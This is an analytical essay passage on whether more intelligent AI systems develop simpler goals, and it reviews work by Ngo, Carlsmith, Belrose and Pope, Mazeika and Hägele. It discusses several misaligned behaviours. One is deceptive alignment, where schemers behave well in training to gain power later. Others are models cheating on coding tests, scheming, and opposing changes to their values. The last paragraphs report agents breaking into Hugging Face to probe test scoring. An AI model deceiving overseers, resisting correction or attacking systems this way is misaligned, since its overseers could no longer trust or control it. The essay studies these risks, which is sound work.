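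If Heylighen is right about the training text, the complexity of a model's values comes from the people who wrote that text. A more intelligent model might pick up subtleties that a weaker one would miss. But if developers trained an equally intelligent machine only on factory records and rewarded it for output, Heylighen's argument would give no reason to expect it to care about anything besides output.

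## Whether greater intelligence makes goals simpler

Some people expect the average description length of an agent's final goal to fall as its intelligence rises, which is the opposite of what the sophistication argument predicts. If they're right, a superintelligence would probably want something cruder than we do. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, set out a detailed argument for this view in 2024. He was trying to restate Yudkowsky's reasons for expecting squiggle maximizers in terms that made sense to him, and he doesn't claim that the argument is right or that Yudkowsky would accept it.

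Ngo argues that more intelligent agents have to compress their representations, the internal descriptions they use to think about the world. The goals that are simplest to represent apply everywhere and break into small parts that an agent can score separately. One example is filling the universe with copies of one tiny pattern. If compression continues for long enough, and affects goals as well as beliefs, AIs will drift toward such goals. An AI could still have many goals at once, since Ngo claims only that some of them would take this form.

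### Prediction and compression

Ngo thinks of intelligence as the ability to discover and use patterns. Someone who recognizes a cat in a photograph can remember "cat asleep on a sofa" and a few details, and forget the pixels. A scientific law similarly condenses thousands of measurements. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter, who created a prize for programs that compress text, is the best-known advocate of the idea that intelligence is a matter of compression.

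Prediction and compression have an exact mathematical connection. If a program gives probability p to the word that actually comes next, an efficient code can record that word in about

log₂(1/p) bits

A program that gives each word in a book a probability of one in a thousand, just before reading it, needs about 10 bits to store each word. A program that gives each word a probability of one half needs only one bit, so it can store the book in about a tenth of the space. Language models learn by predicting text, and Ngo takes their success as strong support for Hutter's view.

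But the program takes up space too, and the most capable language models are enormous. Ngo addresses this in a follow-up to his original argument. All of chemistry follows in principle from the equations of particle physics, but deriving every fact from them would take a chemist far too long. People and language models both store huge numbers of facts they could in theory work out, because looking them up is faster. A mind that learns a powerful new theory will usually keep the old facts, and may need more space than before.

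A more capable mind also represents more things. A professional mathematician has a neater grasp of calculus than a student does, and has concepts from fields the student has never heard of. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a mind has 100 concepts of 50 bits each, or 5,000 bits in total. Learning might shrink each concept to 20 bits and add 300 new ones of the same size, bringing the total to 8,000. Goals could likewise become more complex in total even as each one becomes simpler, as seems to have happened between the paramecium and the mathematician.

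Ngo proposes replacing compression with what he calls systematicity, which is roughly how far a mind could rederive its detailed representations from a few simple ones at the top. He gives the example of a park ranger who knows many facts about the park's animals and then learns the theory of evolution. The ranger still knows all the facts, but can now see which of them have the same explanation and make better guesses about a species that has just moved in. Ngo also compares a simple mind to a company with few employees, and a systematic mind to a company with few rival power blocs, where people take their disputes to a higher authority instead of fighting them out.

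Ngo says that he can't justify this premise rigorously. It is plausible, but it supports his conclusion less than the original premise did, because a mind could have many final goals as long as it had settled how to rank them.

### Goals that break into parts

Ngo calls a goal decomposable if an agent can score an outcome by scoring its parts separately and adding up the results:

U = u(part 1) + u(part 2) + u(part 3) + …

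The parts can be moments in time, regions of space, possible worlds or features.

A shopkeeper's goal of maximizing revenue is decomposable over time, because each day's takings can be added up. A novelist's goal usually isn't, because the quality of the last page depends on the pages before it. A machine's goal of making paperclips is decomposable over space, because it can count them one box at a time, but nobody could measure how much justice there is in each tiny region of space.

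A goal is decomposable over possible worlds if the agent can score each way things might turn out, multiply each score by its probability and add the results, as the paperclip maximizer did with its coin toss. Suppose a mother has one concert ticket and wants her two children to have an equal chance of getting it. Her goal isn't decomposable this way, because fairness is a property of the whole lottery, not of either result. A goal can include ordinary risk aversion and still be decomposable, although Ngo gives dislike of risk as another reason why a goal might not be. For example, an agent that scores x dollars as √x avoids risk, but it still scores a gamble by summing over possible worlds. It gives a coin toss between $100 and nothing a score of ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5, the same score as a certain $25.

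A restaurant critic who gives up to ten points each for food, service and decor, and adds them up, has tastes that are decomposable by feature, unlike a critic who thinks good service is worthless when the food is inedible.

Decomposability over space may also explain why the patterns would be small. A machine that scores one point per object gets the most points by making the smallest object that still counts, though Yudkowsky thinks the size is unimportant.

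A goal can be decomposable and still apply to only a small area, so Ngo also argues that the simplest goals are broad in scope. Consider a machine that wants as many squiggles as possible "in this room". It needs a rule for whether the cupboard is part of the room, whether a squiggle halfway through the doorway counts, and what happens if somebody knocks down a wall. "In our lightcone" sounds more grandiose but may be easier to define. Our future lightcone is the region of space and time that a signal sent from here could reach, given that nothing travels faster than light. If we measure positions x, y, z and time t from here and now, and ignore the expansion of the universe, it is every point where

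x² + y² + z² ≤ c²t² and t ≥ 0

with c as the speed of light. A goal limited to the room gives a machine little reason to seize more resources once the room is full. A goal that covers the lightcone gives it a reason to take everything it can reach.

It might seem simpler still to drop the boundary and want as many squiggles as possible, full stop. Ngo's first version said this, but the researcher Scott Garrabrant pointed out that utility functions with no upper limit violate standard requirements of rationality. A classic illustration is a gamble that pays 2 squiggles with probability ½, 4 with probability ¼, 8 with probability ⅛ and so on. Its average payoff is

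½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

which is infinite, so the machine would give up any finite number of squiggles for one ticket. A machine that avoids such trouble needs some further rule, and the rule makes its goal longer.

Which goal is simpler depends on the concepts the agent already has. The lightcone is simpler than the room for a mind whose basic concepts come from physics, but a cleaning robot has the concept of a room and may have no concept of a lightcone. Ngo expects a superintelligence to think more like a physicist. But it would presumably still need the concept of a room if it had to deal with people, just as it would need the concept of a paperclip.

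Decomposable goals aren't always the shortest. A rule that scores a machine by the scarcest of its sixteen products is no longer than a rule that adds them up, but only the sum is decomposable over features. Making as many different kinds of object as possible is also a short goal, but it isn't decomposable over space, because whether an object adds to the total depends on what exists elsewhere. If goals with short descriptions survive, goals with varied outcomes have some chance of surviving too. A goal about the machine's own inputs, such as keeping a reward signal high, may be shorter than any goal about the arrangement of matter.

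Networks that recognize images don't seem to be biased toward small things. Their early layers respond to edges and patches of color, and their later layers respond to large structures such as a whole dog. If a network's goal were built from the features in its later layers, the goal might be about objects much bigger than a molecule.

Ngo has since moved away from treating goals as scores. In *On Goal-Models*, he suggests that an intelligent agent may have something more like a model of how it wants the world to be. An architect who wants to build a great cathedral has a sense of how the parts should fit together, and can't grade the result by adding up points for the windows and the arches. It may not even make sense to ask what chance of one cathedral the architect would trade for a better chance of another. Ngo calls utility functions "global but shallow", because they score every possible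 world on fairly simple features, and goal-models "local but deep". He describes the idea as inchoate, but if it is roughly right, highly intelligent agents could have goals that can't be broken down into scores for separate features, and a central part of his earlier argument would fail.

### Whether goals shrink along with beliefs

Even if greater intelligence compresses an agent's beliefs, it need not compress the agent's goals. Beliefs have to match reality, and a shorter theory that fits the data is often a better one. Goals face no comparable pressure to be short. For example, AIXI, Hutter's formula for an ideal agent, favors simple hypotheses about the agent's surroundings. The agent's goal is to collect a reward that comes from outside, and the preference for simplicity doesn't change what earns that reward.

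A goal's description can become shorter without the goal changing. For example, an AI might have to choose a number from 1 to 10, with the goal of choosing 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10. Once it learns the concept of an even number, it can describe its goal in one word instead of a list, but it will still accept the same numbers. If greater intelligence only shortens descriptions in this way, a machine with humane values will end up with a very efficient description of those values.

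So Ngo's argument depends on compression that loses part of the original goal. He replies to the example about even numbers that many goals, like that of Taylor's phlogiston collector, have no exact translation into a better ontology. Someone who believes the Earth is flat might dream of reaching its edge. We could express this goal in modern terms only by describing an imaginary world with different laws of physics, where every photograph from space is fake. Hardly anyone who learned the truth would keep such a cumbersome goal. They would want something similar that is simple in the new ontology, such as going into space, reaching one of the poles, or exploring wherever nobody has been.

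The same thing can happen, less dramatically, when the old concept turns out to be messy. People once thought air was a basic substance, and someone might have had a goal about it. Air turned out to be about 78% nitrogen, 21% oxygen and 0.93% argon. That person now has to decide whether a mixture with slightly different proportions is still air, and whether the same mixture is still air at a thousand times the pressure. They could settle every case separately, which would make the goal very long, or decide that they care about gas in general.

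But a person who wanted air in order to breathe would not accept a room full of chlorine. Replacing "air" with "gas" is a mistake by that person's own standards because it loses what they cared about, and a more intelligent agent should be better at noticing this. The flat-Earth case is different because the old goal was impossible, so the explorer had to choose a new one. Ngo's reply is therefore convincing for goals that rest on false beliefs, less convincing for goals whose concepts are only messy, and weak for goals that translate cleanly into the agent's new concepts.

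His follow-up gives two more reasons to expect goals and beliefs to simplify together. First, they are hard to tell apart, as Taylor also argues. Wanting something for its own sake is much like having a deep-rooted belief that it would be good, in some vague sense of "good", so a process that simplifies a mind's beliefs may simplify this one too. Second, an agent with many conflicting goals and no easy way to resolve the conflicts will struggle to act coherently. An agent that pursues its goals hard will also encounter strange cases more often than we do, because it will look for them, as Petersen's machine would with paperclips 20 nanometers long. If it classifies each case arbitrarily, its concepts will become more and more complex, but looking for principles that cover all the cases already makes its goals more systematic.

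However, an agent can settle conflicts between its goals without merging them, by deciding how much of one it would give up for how much of another. With sixteen goals, this takes fifteen exchange rates, which add only modestly to the description, and the agent keeps all sixteen. The problem of strange cases is harder to avoid, but an agent could leave a question open until it matters, as courts do, and most of the questions might never come up.

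### From a list of goods to pleasure

Ngo thinks a process he calls value systematization would simplify an agent's goals. In *Value systematization*, he defines it as an agent learning to represent its earlier values as "examples or special cases of other simpler and more broadly-scoped values". He considers this the most plausible way for an AGI to acquire a broad, misaligned goal that would give it a reason to take over.

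His main example is utilitarianism, the view that we should bring about as much welfare as possible. A person may start by valuing honesty, dignity and kindness separately, then come to see them all as rules of thumb that usually promote welfare. This person will behave much as before in ordinary life, but differently in unfamiliar cases, such as a thought experiment in which one lie would save a thousand strangers from a headache. This makes the process worrying in an AI, because its developers would mostly see how it behaves in ordinary cases.

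Utilitarians also disagree about what welfare is, and Ngo arranges their views by how much each gives up for simplicity. Objective list theories have to specify many separate goods, such as knowledge and friendship. Preference theories replace the list with getting what one wants, but then a wish to count blades of grass matters as much as an equally strong wish to raise a family. They also need a definition of a preference, which may be complicated. Hedonism drops everything except pleasure. Some extreme hedonists don't mind whether anyone recognizable as a person feels the pleasure, and talk of filling the universe with "hedonium", matter arranged in whatever way produces the most happiness. If the best arrangement were a small circuit, they would want to fill the universe with copies of it.

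The comparison with hedonistic utilitarians is uncomfortably close, but it is weak evidence that greater intelligence makes goals simpler. Pure hedonistic utilitarianism is a minority view among philosophers, and most people who study the same arguments do not go as far as endorsing hedonium. Ngo says, without giving data, that sympathy for the view is strongly correlated with intelligence. Even if he is right, differences in intelligence among humans are too small for us to learn much from them about a far more capable mind. Many professed hedonists also still listen to complicated music and care about their families. Ngo accepts that few of them are fully committed, but finds it striking that they care about hedonium at all.

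People may also simplify their morality for reasons that a machine wouldn't share. Humans can reason explicitly about only a few principles at a time, so a theory with one principle is much easier to use. Philosophers can win admiration for an elegant theory. Someone may even simplify their values by accident, by using "welfare" for years as shorthand for many particular goods and then forgetting that it was shorthand. A machine with a better memory and more room for detail would have less reason to simplify. People also often say that what they care about has become more intricate since childhood, which is the reverse of Ngo's pattern.

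Hedonists chose the simplest theory that kept something they already valued a great deal, not the theory with the shortest description. "Maximize the amount of iron" is much shorter, but no philosopher has been tempted by it. An agent that cared about simplicity above everything else would end up wanting nothing, since no goal is shorter than an empty one. A preference for simplicity therefore can't fully determine an agent's goals, and whatever the agent already values will limit how far it simplifies them. By this reasoning, an AI would end up with a simplified version of its earlier values, which could be horrible but would not be arbitrary. For example, if developers had trained it to please its users, it might want vast numbers of tiny programs that register approval.

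### A goal that changes behind good behavior

Training should hinder this, because developers reward useful behavior and an AI that made squiggles would get low scores. Ngo's answer relies on deceptive alignment, in which an AI behaves well during training because it expects to achieve more of its own goal later if people trust it. Such an AI would have to know it was in training and understand how training worked.

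Under those conditions almost any broad goal leads to the same behavior. An AI that wants squiggles and an AI that wants the universe filled with clocks would both write the helpful report that their developers asked for. Suppose that training also includes some pressure toward simplicity, which engineers often add deliberately and call regularization. In a simplified form, training then favors whatever has the highest value of

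score(behavior) − λK(goal)

where λ is the strength of the pressure. If every broad goal produces the same behavior, the first term is the same for all of them and only the second makes a difference. People might hope that regularization would slowly remove a hidden bad goal. Ngo suggests that it could instead replace a moderately bad goal with a simpler and worse one, and that an AI could become steadily more misaligned in this way without any visible change, even if it was aligned at the beginning.

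This argument shows why good behavior alone wouldn't reassure someone who already suspected deception. But it only works if the AI has a broad goal, understands its situation and plans to wait, and if its behavior is almost independent of its goal. If its goal affects how carefully it works or how it handles unusual requests, training can still favor some goals over others.

The gain in simplicity may also be small. Even for an agent with a billion concepts, replacing a goal that combines fifty of them with a goal that uses only one saves about 1,500 bits, which is very little for a network with billions of parameters. A slight pressure toward simple goals could still matter over a long training run if nothing opposed it. But random changes to the parameters could then matter too, and they might push toward complex goals, since there are far more of those than simple ones. It is also unclear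 whether regularization penalizes long goals in the way the formula assumes. That depends on which kinds of simplicity neural networks favor.

### An agent's reasons to resist

Ngo looks for principled reasons why AIs might not develop the simplest possible goals. One is that people will try to prevent it by looking inside the AIs' networks, testing them with deliberately difficult cases and choosing different designs. He finds this plausible but notes that it more or less assumes alignment will succeed, which believers in squiggle maximizers doubt.

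Ngo gives more weight to the AIs' own interests. Agents normally have a reason to protect their goals, so an AI should be willing to tolerate some untidiness, and even give up some intelligence, to keep the goals it has. This reason doesn't weaken as AIs become more intelligent, and a more capable AI would presumably protect its goals better. Ngo calls this argument an intuition and asks what ideal agents would look like if preserving their goals mattered as much as simplicity does in AIXI. He also says the argument counts mainly against squiggles and much less against other misaligned goals, since an AI could protect an elaborate bad goal just as firmly.

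This is probably the most serious problem for the argument, but it applies only to agents that can foresee a change and act on it. A network in the middle of training may be unable to influence how its parameters change. The argument for simplification is therefore most plausible early on, before an AI has much control over itself. Ngo, however, originally applied it to superintelligence.

### The cost of keeping a complex goal

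Sometimes an agent might simplify its goal on purpose. One of Bostrom's reasons for changing a final goal was that a rarely used part may not be worth the cost of storing or processing it, even judged by the goal the agent has now. If p is the chance that the part will ever matter and v is how much the agent would lose by not having it when it did, deleting it makes sense when

cost of keeping it > p × v

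For example, a machine might have detailed preferences about how to treat a species that it has good reason to think is extinct. Suppose keeping these preferences uses resources that could make one paperclip, and there is a one-in-a-million chance that deleting them would lose the equivalent of 100,000 paperclips. The machine should delete them, because doing so gains one paperclip and has an expected loss of only a tenth of one.

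Saving storage would give an AI little reason to simplify its goals. Even a goal that took a hundred million bits to write down would fit in about 12 megabytes, roughly the size of a few photographs. That would be a tiny share of the memory available to a machine that controlled a planet, and a mistake about what it wanted would be far worse for it than using the extra memory. Limited processing is a stronger reason to simplify, since an agent may compare millions of plans a second and can't check each one against a thousand considerations. But it could use a short approximation for most decisions and consult the full version for important ones, much as people follow a budget without thinking about everything they want money for. The danger is that the full goal could be lost in tiny machines with little memory, such as probes that carry only the approximation and copy themselves for a very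 long time.

Another possible advantage of simple goals is that they are easier to preserve when an AI rewrites itself. Suppose a goal has m separate parts, and each redesign has a probability q of damaging any given part. If the damage to each part is independent, the chance that the whole goal survives r redesigns is

(1 − q)^(m × r)

If q, the chance that a redesign changes any given part of a goal, is one in a thousand, then after 50 redesigns a goal with one part has about a 95% chance of being unchanged, while a goal with 100 parts has less than a 1% chance. These numbers are invented, but many other choices also give a large gap. A simple goal would also be easier to check for in a successor, so an AI with a simple goal could safely improve itself more often, and might become more capable than rivals with more complicated goals.

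A goal can be damaged when a new design has new concepts and someone has to translate the goal into them. Ordinary copying poses little risk, because computers can copy a file of any length almost perfectly. "Intact" is also a strict standard, since a goal can lose some parts and still be recognizably the same. After 50 redesigns, the goal with 100 parts would on average have about five damaged parts, which might or might not ruin it, depending on how much each part matters. But if a goal had only one concept and that concept turned out to be confused, as the concept of jade did, the machine would have nothing else in its goal to help it decide what it had meant.

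## What goals trained systems show

Training methods probably push networks toward some kind of simplicity, but it is harder to say whether that includes simple goals. Researchers have made theoretical arguments about this and, since 2025, have run a few experiments on real models.

### Why training favors some simple functions

A network can usually fit its training examples in an enormous number of ways. The AI researchers Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, give the example of a network that learned to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers, and an answer can be any of 19,999 sums, so the number of ways to match pairs with answers is

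19,999^100,000,000 ≈ 10^430,100,828

The network was trained on only 992 pairs. About 10^430,096,561 of the possible rules get all 992 right, and almost all of those give nonsense for the other pairs. Yet networks trained this way can correctly add pairs that were not in their training data.

Networks can learn bad rules. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to score almost perfectly on their training examples and no better than chance on others. These networks had parameters close to those of networks that do well on new examples, so ordinary training must somehow avoid the bad parameters.

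One explanation is that more settings of the parameters produce simple rules. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a network has 100 on-off switches. A rule that needs 20 of them in particular positions leaves 80 free, so 2⁸⁰ settings produce it. A rule that needs 30 leaves only 2⁷⁰. The simpler rule has 1,024 times as many settings, and a search that starts from random settings is more likely to come across it. A theorem called the Levin bound expresses a similar idea:

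P(f) ≤ 2^(−K(f) + c)

where P(f) is the probability that random parameters produce the function f, and c is a constant that doesn't depend on f. The AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith, in *Simplicity arguments for scheming*, suspects that the theorem is nearly empty, because whichever functions are likeliest automatically get short codes. He takes more seriously some experiments in which networks with random parameters really did produce simple functions more often, by a practical measure of complexity. The explanation he finds most compelling is that a rule that uses few parameters leaves the rest free for other work that raises the score.

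A simple theory is often more accurate than a complex one, but Carlsmith points out that the same isn't true of goals unless there are moral facts to discover. Simplicity may still affect which goals a system learns. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay describes a 2023 experiment by Langosco and colleagues that resembles the maze with the green exits. The researchers trained a network to collect a coin in a video game, and the coin was always at the right-hand edge of the level. The network learned to go right, which is presumably a simpler goal than collecting the coin and earned the same score. Moving the coin around in just a couple of percent of the training games was enough to make the network learn to go for the coin.

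### How much a simple goal would save

The case for simple goals seems strongest for a schemer, an AI that behaves well in training in order to gain power later. As in Ngo's argument, training could give a schemer whichever long-term goal is simplest, while an honest model has to have the goal its developers intended, which may be complicated. Carlsmith estimates how much simpler the schemer's goal could be.

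He starts with a model that has a trillion parameters. If it uses 1% of them for concepts as complex as honesty, and has at least 10,000 such concepts, then each concept takes at most about

0.01 × 10¹² / 10⁴ = 10⁶

parameters. A goal that took one parameter instead of a million would free up only a millionth of the network. Even this overstates the saving, because a schemer also needs the concept of honesty. It has to know what its developers want in order to fake it. The extra cost of being honest is only whatever it takes to connect that concept to the model's motives.

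Carlsmith compares pleasure with wabi-sabi, the Japanese appreciation of imperfect, impermanent beauty. Wabi-sabi is harder to learn about, but it isn't clear that someone who understands both needs more brainpower to aim at wabi-sabi than at pleasure. Even if simple concepts take slightly fewer bits to specify, a model with 2⁵⁰ concepts (about a million billion) needs only about 50 bits to specify one. At one parameter per bit, a trillion-parameter model would use at most 50 fewer parameters for the simplest goal than for an average one.

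Assuming very strong selection for simplicity also leads to strange predictions. Suppose "maximize hydrogen" is the simplest long-term goal for a model that knows physics. If only simplicity mattered, a model trained to collect gold coins would end up wanting hydrogen, which had nothing to do with its training. Carlsmith doubts this and finds it more natural to expect some goal involving gold. If training makes the concepts it relies on easier to turn into goals, the developers' intended goal gets the same help. Carlsmith concludes that schemers probably can have simpler goals than honest models, though the difference may be quite small.

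Other small differences could outweigh this one. For example, a schemer has to work out when to behave and when to stop, and that could easily take more parameters than the 50 it saves on its goal.

Belrose and Pope reject the whole approach, though their main target is a related argument that relies on counting. According to *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026), the general form is that if there are many more Xs than Ys, we should expect an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y. Far more goals would lead an AI to scheme than to be honest, so by this reasoning we should expect schemers. Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning wrongly predicts the network trained on 992 sums will learn nonsense.

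This refutes a count that treats every possible network as equally likely. Commenters on the essay reply that we can weight each goal by how readily training would produce it. A weighted count is consistent with networks learning to add, and it might still put most of the weight on goals that people would hate. The reply is fair, but it makes the conclusion depend entirely on the weights, which nobody knows.

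Belrose and Pope also parody the simplicity argument. A network that memorizes its training examples can give the same answer to everything else, which is simpler than adding, so training should favor memorizing. But the parody ignores the cost of memorizing. Storing the 992 answers takes about

992 × log₂ 19,999 ≈ 14,200 bits

and a program that adds can be much shorter than that. Simplicity, properly counted, favors the network that adds. Belrose has acknowledged that the essay treats simplicity in less depth than counting.

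A better objection in the essay is that networks seem to favor a kind of simplicity in which small changes in input produce small changes in output. A schemer, however, must change its behavior dramatically on a subtle cue that nobody is watching. This is a serious objection, although language models already respond to subtle cues, and one added "not" can reverse an answer. The objection falls far short of justifying the essay's estimate that the chance of scheming arising by itself is perhaps 0.1% or less.

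Belrose and Pope also doubt that networks have goals in the sense the argument needs. They think a network learns many habits that different situations trigger, and that people summarize some of these habits by saying it has a goal. They imagine a hospital system that generates many plans and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to end in a malpractice suit. If the system had more plans to choose from, it would find ones that get extreme scores from the classifier, such as cleaning the operating room constantly and never operating, rather than start blackmailing the hospital's managers.

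The example shows that a short objective inside a system may be a poor guide to what the system does in the world. It is less reassuring than Belrose and Pope intend, because a hospital that never operates does avoid being sued over operations. Like the paperclip factory, but on a smaller scale, a hospital that followed such plans would pursue a simple goal at people's expense.

### Motives that earn the same reward

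*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) considers simplicity alongside other influences on which motives a trained model develops. Its central idea is that training strengthens whatever patterns in a model lead to behavior that gets those patterns strengthened. The essay defines a motive broadly, as a pattern that favors actions the model predicts will lead to some result. That result could be paperclips over the long run or just a closing bracket after every opening one.

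Suppose developers train a coding agent and reward it for each test its program passes, with extra points from another model that rates its work. An agent that wants reward and a schemer that wants paperclips will both try to get the highest score. An agent could also have what the essay calls a kludge, a bundle of motives such as passing the correct tests, passing the faulty tests, and pleasing the rater. With the right balance between these motives, this agent would score as well as the other two.

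Reward and paperclips are both simple goals, while a messy mix of motives and habits takes longer to describe. A bias toward simplicity would favor the simple goals, because one general motive can produce the right behavior everywhere with fewer parameters. A general motive also helps in unfamiliar tasks, where the agent may have no suitable habit. But habits are faster, because the agent doesn't have to work out how each step serves a distant goal. And if developers use only a handful of scoring methods, an agent could manage with about one motive for each.

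Flawed scoring puts the motives that developers intend at a disadvantage. If a faulty test rewards a wrong answer, an agent that wants to write good code will score slightly lower than one that just wants to pass tests. But real training doesn't push models to the highest possible score. Many models probably finish training without trying certain kinds of cheating that would have raised their scores, and they keep much of the character they acquired by imitating human writing.

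Some models behave as if they had different motives in different situations. According to the essay, Anthropic researchers studied a model that tried to cheat on programming tasks but behaved well in conversation. According to the same essay, another Anthropic model, Claude 3 Opus, occasionally schemes to protect animal welfare in some settings and to avoid harm in others, though it may care about both all the time. Either way, its motives look more like a short list of human concerns than a desire for paperclips.

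*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026), a follow-up by the same writer, concedes that the model leaves out cultural change among AIs that share memories and messages, as well as reflection, which might turn out to be the main influence on what AIs want. So even a correct account of what training produces might not be enough to predict what a superintelligence would want after thinking about its goals for a long time.

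### Choices between pairs of outcomes

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether language models have consistent preferences. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time, asked each model which state of the world it would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B".

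The researchers asked each question several times and swapped the order of the options, so that a model that tended to pick "A" would be scored as having no preference. Since 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, they used a program to choose the most informative pairs instead of asking about all of them.

The researchers then looked for a set of utilities that would explain the answers. They treated the utility of each outcome x as a bell curve with an average μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which allows for some inconsistency. The probability that a model picks x over y is then

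P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell curve gives a value below z. For example, if x has an average of 2, y has an average of 1, and both have a variance of ½, the model should pick x with probability Φ(1), or about 84% of the time. If a model's choices are a muddle, no set of utilities will predict them well.

The fit improved as models got larger. Larger models also had more decisive preferences, and those preferences formed fewer cycles like the one with tea, coffee and milk. Random answers would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models produced one in less than 1%. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average value of its possible results, and to valuing a situation for what it was likely to lead to.

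The researchers also asked open-ended questions, such as which painting a model would save from a burning museum. The largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. This suggests that the utilities describe more than a habit of answering "A" or "B", though they don't explain many of the answers.

Some of the preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI released in 2024, seemed to value one Japanese life as much as about ten American lives, and its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Larger models tended to dislike gaining power by coercion, which is reassuring, but they were also more opposed than smaller models to having their values changed. Preferences were more alike among larger models, and Mazeika and colleagues suspect that this is because developers train them on much of the same text.

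These results don't necessarily show that the models have values of their own. A person who had to choose between thousands of pairs of unlikely events would also produce a ranking, even if they hadn't cared about most of the events beforehand. A model may be predicting which answer a typical writer would give, and a larger model would do that more consistently. GPT-4o may also deny, when asked directly, that it prefers one country's people to another's. Mazeika and colleagues take the pattern in its choices as evidence of hidden values, but direct questions and choices between pairs may instead set off different habits.

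The figure of ten lives for one deserves particular caution. To find such exchange rates, the researchers fitted a curve to the utility of N lives in each country:

U(N) = a ln N + b

Suppose two countries have the same a but different values of b. The numbers of lives that the model values equally are then in the ratio

N₁ / N₂ = e^((b₂ − b₁) / a)

A ratio of ten requires a difference in b of about 2.3 if a is 1, but only 0.23 if a is 0.1. So a model whose preferences depend little on the number of lives can seem extremely biased between two countries when it only slightly prefers one to the other.

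The models' utility curve flattens as the numbers rise, unlike a paperclip maximizer's, so going from one life to ten is as much of an improvement as going from ten to a hundred. This flattening is part of the shape of the models' preferences and doesn't measure how complex those preferences are.

A consistent ranking can come from a crude goal or an elaborate one. If a ranking of 500 outcomes has no pattern, it takes about

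log₂(500!) ≈ 3,800 bits

to write down. A paperclip maximizer's ranking would be just as consistent, but a short rule would reproduce it: count the paperclips. To measure complexity, researchers would have to search for the shortest rule that accounts for a model's choices, in terms of the model's own concepts. Mazeika and colleagues did train simple programs to read the utilities off the models' internal activity, and these worked better in larger models. But such a program can combine thousands of internal signals, each with its own weight, so its success doesn't show that the goal is simple.

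### Mistakes that vary from run to run

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, seem at first to have found the reverse. They wanted to know whether capable models fail because they consistently aim at the wrong thing or because they behave erratically. They gave models the same task many times and divided the average error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one. Variance measures how widely the answers scatter around that average. The researchers define incoherence as variance divided by error, which is the share of the error that comes from inconsistency.

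Suppose the correct answer to a question is 10, and four models each answer it many times. If a model has two answers, it gives each one half the time.

| Answers | Average | Bias² | Variance | Error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 13 | 13 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0% |
| 7 or 13 | 10 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 100% |
| 11 or 15 | 13 | 9 | 4 | 13 | 31% |
| 10 or 12 | 11 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 50% |

The model that answers 10 or 12 is much more accurate than the one that answers 11 or 15, but also more incoherent by this definition. So a model can become more incoherent while its bias and variance both fall.

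The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions about how an AI should behave in risky situations. For the multiple-choice questions, the researchers used three versions of the formula suited to probabilities, and all three gave similar results. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Qwen3. These models date from 2025, and developers have since released far more capable ones.

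The clearest result was that the longer models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their errors became. Part of the reason is that models think longer about harder questions, so Hägele and colleagues also compared attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were substantially more incoherent, even though they were about as accurate as the shorter ones.

Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. Compared with those of smaller models, their errors were more consistent on easy questions and tended to be less consistent on the hardest ones, though this second trend was noisy.

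The researchers also ran a small artificial experiment in which networks learned to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance, meaning that they improved more quickly at aiming for the right point than at moving toward it steadily. This is the closest the study comes to testing a machine with a goal, and the goal was very simple, since a short formula describes the function.

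Averaging E independent answers divides the variance by E and leaves the bias unchanged. If the model that answers 10 or 12 averaged four attempts, its variance would fall from 1 to ¼ and its incoherence from 50% to 20%. But an agent acting in the world often can't undo a step and try again. Settings that let models reason for longer improved their accuracy and reduced incoherence slightly, except in Claude Sonnet 4.

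Hägele and colleagues expect failures of advanced AI to resemble industrial accidents more often than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They warn that this may not hold when the training objective is wrong, as it would be for the owner of the paperclip factory. They believe the scoring in their tasks matched what people wanted. Where it doesn't, a more capable model might follow the bad objective more reliably, so that nearly all of the remaining error was bias.

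The result is also weaker evidence against hidden goals than it may seem. An agent can want one thing and still fail in many different ways, just as a chess player who always wants to win can lose each game through a different blunder. The method also works only on errors, so it would not detect the goal of a schemer that answered every test question correctly to earn people's trust.

The study takes its title from an earlier suggestion by one of its authors, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, that more intelligent things are less well described by a single goal. He asked one group of people to rank AI models, animals, humans and organizations by intelligence, and another group to rank them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. This fits the sophistication argument, but people may know more about the conflicting motives of a famous person or a company than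 those of an ant.

The two studies' findings are compatible, because Mazeika and colleagues measured the consistency of stated preferences and Hägele and colleagues measured the consistency of errors. Someone can have firm political opinions and still make different mistakes every time they do their taxes. Neither study measured how complex a goal is.

### What the agents that attacked Hugging Face wanted

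The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 give a rare view of what motivates AI systems during a long and difficult project. Three outside researchers examined the agents' messages and reasoning for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report from METR, which evaluates AI systems. About 700 agents coordinated the attack over several days, but they seemed mainly interested in understanding how their test was scored, more than in stealing the answers.

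This plan was elaborate, but most people would find its aim petty, which counts against the intuition that clever behavior must come from a grand purpose.

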